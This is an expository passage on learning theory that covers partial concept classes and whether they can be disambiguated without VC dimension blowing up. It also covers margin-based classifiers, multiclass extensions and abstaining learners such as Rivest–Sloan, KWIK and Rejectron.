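Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé (2026), in *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation*, give a simple table that shows part of the reason. The rows are concepts and the columns are inputs. There is one column for each pair of rows, and column (j, k) has 0 in row j, 1 in row k and ⋆ elsewhere. With four rows, the table is:

| | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (2,3) | (2,4) | (3,4) |
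|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⋆ | ⋆ | ⋆ |
| Row 2 | 1 | ⋆ | ⋆ | 0 | 0 | ⋆ |
| Row 3 | ⋆ | 1 | ⋆ | 1 | ⋆ | 0 |
| Row 4 | ⋆ | ⋆ | 1 | ⋆ | 1 | 1 |

Each column contains both a 0 and a 1, so the class shatters each input on its own. Shattering two inputs would require four rows in which both have ordinary labels, but any two columns have at most one such row. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

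However one fills in the table, rows 1 and 2 differ in column (1,2), rows 1 and 3 differ in column (1,3), and so on for every pair, so all four rows are different. With n rows, every filled table has n different rows, although any two of the original rows share only one column in which both have labels.

This alone doesn't force a high VC dimension. If every ⋆ becomes 0, each column contains a single 1, and the VC dimension stays at 1. A careless choice of labels can raise it to at least 2. For example, putting 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four gaps of columns (1,2) and (3,4) can give the rows 00, 11, 10 and 01, which shatter those two inputs.

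Alon and colleagues get a much larger effect by making each column separate many pairs of rows. In their tables, a column has 0 in one group of rows, 1 in another group and ⋆ in the rest. No two rows have opposite labels in more than one column. This keeps the VC dimension at 1, because shattering two columns would require one row with 00 and another with 11, and those rows would have opposite labels in both columns.

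Results from graph theory show that there are tables of this kind with n columns whose conflicts force every filled table to have at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) different rows, where o(1) approaches zero as n grows. This number eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. An ordinary class with VC dimension d has at most about n^d different rows on n inputs, so the VC dimension of the filled tables must grow without bound as n increases. Combining tables of every size, with ⋆ in all the remaining places, gives the class whose every disambiguation has infinite VC dimension.

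The loss is limited when there are few inputs. Alon and colleagues also describe a way to fill in any partial class on a finite set of inputs. If the partial class has VC dimension 1 and there are a million inputs, the filled-in class has VC dimension at most about 320. If the inputs are all black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, this bound rises to about 600,000, although the true loss may be much smaller.

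The loss can occur even for classes that seem very easy to learn. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. Cheung and colleagues construct a partial class that can be learned in this setting with at most two mistakes, although every disambiguation of it has infinite VC dimension. Bourneuf and colleagues reduce the number of mistakes to one.

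### Classifiers with a margin

These classes are artificial, but the same thing happens with linear classifiers, a standard kind that labels points by which side of a flat boundary they are on. The VC dimension of all linear classifiers grows in proportion to the number of features that describe each point. But suppose points near the boundary are undefined, all labelled points lie in a ball of radius R, and the two labelled groups are at least 2γ apart. Alon and colleagues explain that the VC dimension is then at most proportional to R²/γ², however many features there are.

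Bourneuf and colleagues study a version in which each row and column of the table stands for a point on a sphere of radius 1. An entry is 0 if the angle between its two points is at most ε, 1 if the angle is at least 180° − ε, and ⋆ otherwise. Each row is a linear classifier that is undefined in a band around its boundary. If ε is 60°, every labelled point is at least 0.5 from the boundary, so the VC dimension is at most 1/0.5² = 4 by a classic argument about the perceptron, an early learning algorithm.

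Their theorem states that, for every angle ε between 0° and 90° and every whole number k, every way of filling in the table has VC dimension at least k once the sphere has enough dimensions. The partial class has a limit on its VC dimension that doesn't depend on the sphere's dimensions, but no choice of labels for the undefined band preserves such a limit. This settled a question that Alon and colleagues left open in 2021. ChatGPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, discovered the main proofs after the three mathematicians suggested the general approach.

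The proof works on a grid that wraps around at its edges and then carries the result over to the sphere:

1. Every filled table contains a large, regular part in which the label of two points depends only on the distance between them in each coordinate. This step uses Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that are unavoidable in large structures.
2. Pairs that are close together have the label 0 and pairs that are nearly as far apart as possible have the label 1. Among a suitable set of distance lists with the label 0, take the one with the largest total.
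3. Tripling any distance on this list that is not yet at its maximum changes the label to 1, because the total was already the largest for label 0.
4. Many distances are still below their maximum, since otherwise the points would be far enough apart to have the label 1. Each of these distances acts as a separate switch for the label of one input, so k of them shatter k inputs.

Some other classes with a margin lose nothing. In one example, the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a partial concept may label them in any way that keeps inputs labeled 0 at least 0.1 away from inputs labeled 1. The VC dimension is 11, because the class shatters the points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. If the interval is divided into 11 equal cells, each cell is shorter than 0.1, so a partial concept never uses both labels in the same cell, and one can extend its label to the whole cell. The filled class also has VC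 dimension 11. Alon and colleagues use cells like these in any number of dimensions.

When no good disambiguation exists, a learner can still output a total function after each round of training. But Alon and colleagues prove that for some partial classes with VC dimension 1, the set of total functions a successful learner might output must have infinite VC dimension. A ReLU network of fixed size has finite VC dimension, so it could not learn such a class to every level of accuracy, and the network would eventually have to grow with the training set. Their general method has no fixed size because it consults the whole training set for every new input, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

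### Learning where a concept is defined

The learner in this theory never encounters an undefined input, so the theorems don't imply that it needs to recognise one. Both the training and the test inputs come from the true concept's domain of definition, so the learner's output for any other input doesn't affect its score. Outputting ⋆ for a test input counts as a mistake. This setup suits the political example, where either prediction is acceptable, but not a cat-or-dog classifier that will receive photographs of chairs, for which neither label is acceptable.

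Recognising undefined inputs can be much harder than labelling defined ones. Alon and colleagues describe a class in which each concept is 0 on an arbitrary set of inputs and undefined everywhere else. The label 1 never occurs, so the VC dimension is 0, and a program that always outputs 0 is right on every defined input without any training. But because the set is arbitrary, a learner that has seen whether each of 100 inputs out of 1,000 is defined still knows nothing about the other 900. This resembles a function from computability theory that equals 1 wherever it is defined, although no program can decide where it is defined.

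Suppose the training examples include undefined inputs and the learner has to predict ⋆ as a third label. Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is learnable in this setting if and only if it and the collection of its domains both have finite VC dimension, where a domain counts as a concept that is 1 on the defined inputs and 0 on the others. They also prove that, under this condition, replacing every ⋆ with 0 gives an ordinary class with finite VC dimension. A learnable partial class can therefore lack a learnable disambiguation only if its domains are too varied to learn. Division does not have this problem because its only domain is the set of pairs in which y is not zero.

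A richer set of replacement labels can make a difference, as the table shows for the class of concepts that are 0 on an arbitrary set, with infinitely many possible inputs.

| Replacement for ⋆ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learnable without examples, because every concept becomes the same |
| One shared label, "undefined" | Not learnable, because the learner has to find an arbitrary set |
| A different label for each concept | Learnable, because a single new label identifies the concept |

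Any learnable partial class stays learnable if each concept gives its undefined inputs its own new label. The learner can identify the whole concept from a single training example with such a label. If a large training set contains none, undefined inputs are probably rare, and the learner can use a method for the partial class. Such labeling isn't practical, because whoever labels the undefined examples has to know the entire concept already. But it shows that a disambiguation can fail because it has too few labels.

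*On Learnability and Disambiguation of Multiclass Partial Concept Classes* (2026) proves results of this kind for tasks with any number of ordinary labels, even infinitely many. Giving undefined inputs simple labels can make a learnable task unlearnable. Richer labels may keep the task learnable, and the complexity of the labels trades off against the number of examples needed to learn it.

With so many labels, learnability also needs a new measure. Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022), in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework*, had extended partial classes to any finite number of labels. In that setting, the Natarajan dimension determines whether a class is learnable. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which one can choose two different labels per input and find every combination of the chosen labels in the class. It no longer determines learnability when there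 are infinitely many labels. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) reports that some classes with Natarajan dimension 1 are not learnable. The 2026 paper proves that a more complicated measure, the DS dimension, determines which partial classes are learnable.

### Learners that may abstain

Some learning methods come with guarantees about when they abstain. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) let a program answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The program is reliable if it never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". The method is also useful if, with high probability, the program answers "I don't know" for only a small share of inputs from the training distribution.

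One method keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers only when all of them give the same label. Suppose the candidates are cut-offs, which label smaller numbers 0 and larger numbers 1, and the examples label 3 as 0 and 7 as 1. The program can then label every number up to 3 and every number from 7 upwards, but it outputs "I don't know" for 5 because the remaining cut-offs label it differently.

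This requires correct training labels and a list of candidates that includes the true concept. For complicated concepts, the list would be too long to search, so Rivest and Sloan add a teacher who breaks the concept into simple steps and teaches one per lesson. For example, they split a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependant into seven steps, each combining earlier results with "and" or "or". *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that, without such help, even learning rectangles under this definition can take an exponential number of examples.

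Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it receives information about the correct answer. With a finite list of candidates and no noise, the learner answers when all the remaining candidates agree. Each "I don't know" then rules out at least one candidate, so with m candidates the learner abstains at most m − 1 times.

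In one example, a bar has 10 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is also there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict whether a fight will break out in a given group, or abstain. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose the two people, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that instead memorised the outcome for every group could abstain 1,024 times.

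A learner that must never be wrong, but may abstain, needs feedback after every abstention. It may also abstain far more often than a learner that guesses would make mistakes. Suppose the label is "yes" when certain of n yes-or-no features are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that abstains when unsure may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

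Goldwasser and colleagues allow the test inputs to come from any distribution, or even from an adversary who knows the trained classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h and then receives all the test inputs without labels. It searches the same class of classifiers for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no such classifier remains. The search continues as long as h is wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, because the true concept fits the training examples and disagrees with h on those inputs.

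For a class with VC dimension d, n training examples and n test inputs, let

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected classifier gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of the test distribution and rejects at most ε* of the training distribution. For intervals, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 0.045, so with at least 99% probability, at most about 9% of test inputs get a wrong answer and at most about 4.5% of inputs like the training examples are rejected. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the combined rate of errors and rejections can't fall faster than in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

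The method needs the test inputs in advance, although an operator can run it afterwards to find suspicious groups. It also assumes that the true concept belongs to the known class and doesn't change. It may reject any number of test inputs, including all of them if they have nothing in common with the training examples. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a variant trained on lower-case letters mostly rejected capitals when the test included both. Those capitals were unfamiliar, but each still had a correct name.

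Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every test input has a correct label, so their learner rejects inputs whose labels the examples leave in doubt. It can still fail to reject an undefined input. For example, if 3 and 5 both have the label 1, every interval that fits the examples also contains 4, so the learner labels 4 as 1 even if the task is undefined there.

If the class also included candidates that are undefined at some point, and that point could be anywhere, a learner that must never be wrong would have to say "I don't know" for every number it hadn't seen. It can answer for new inputs only if the class restricts where the task may be undefined, as it does for division.
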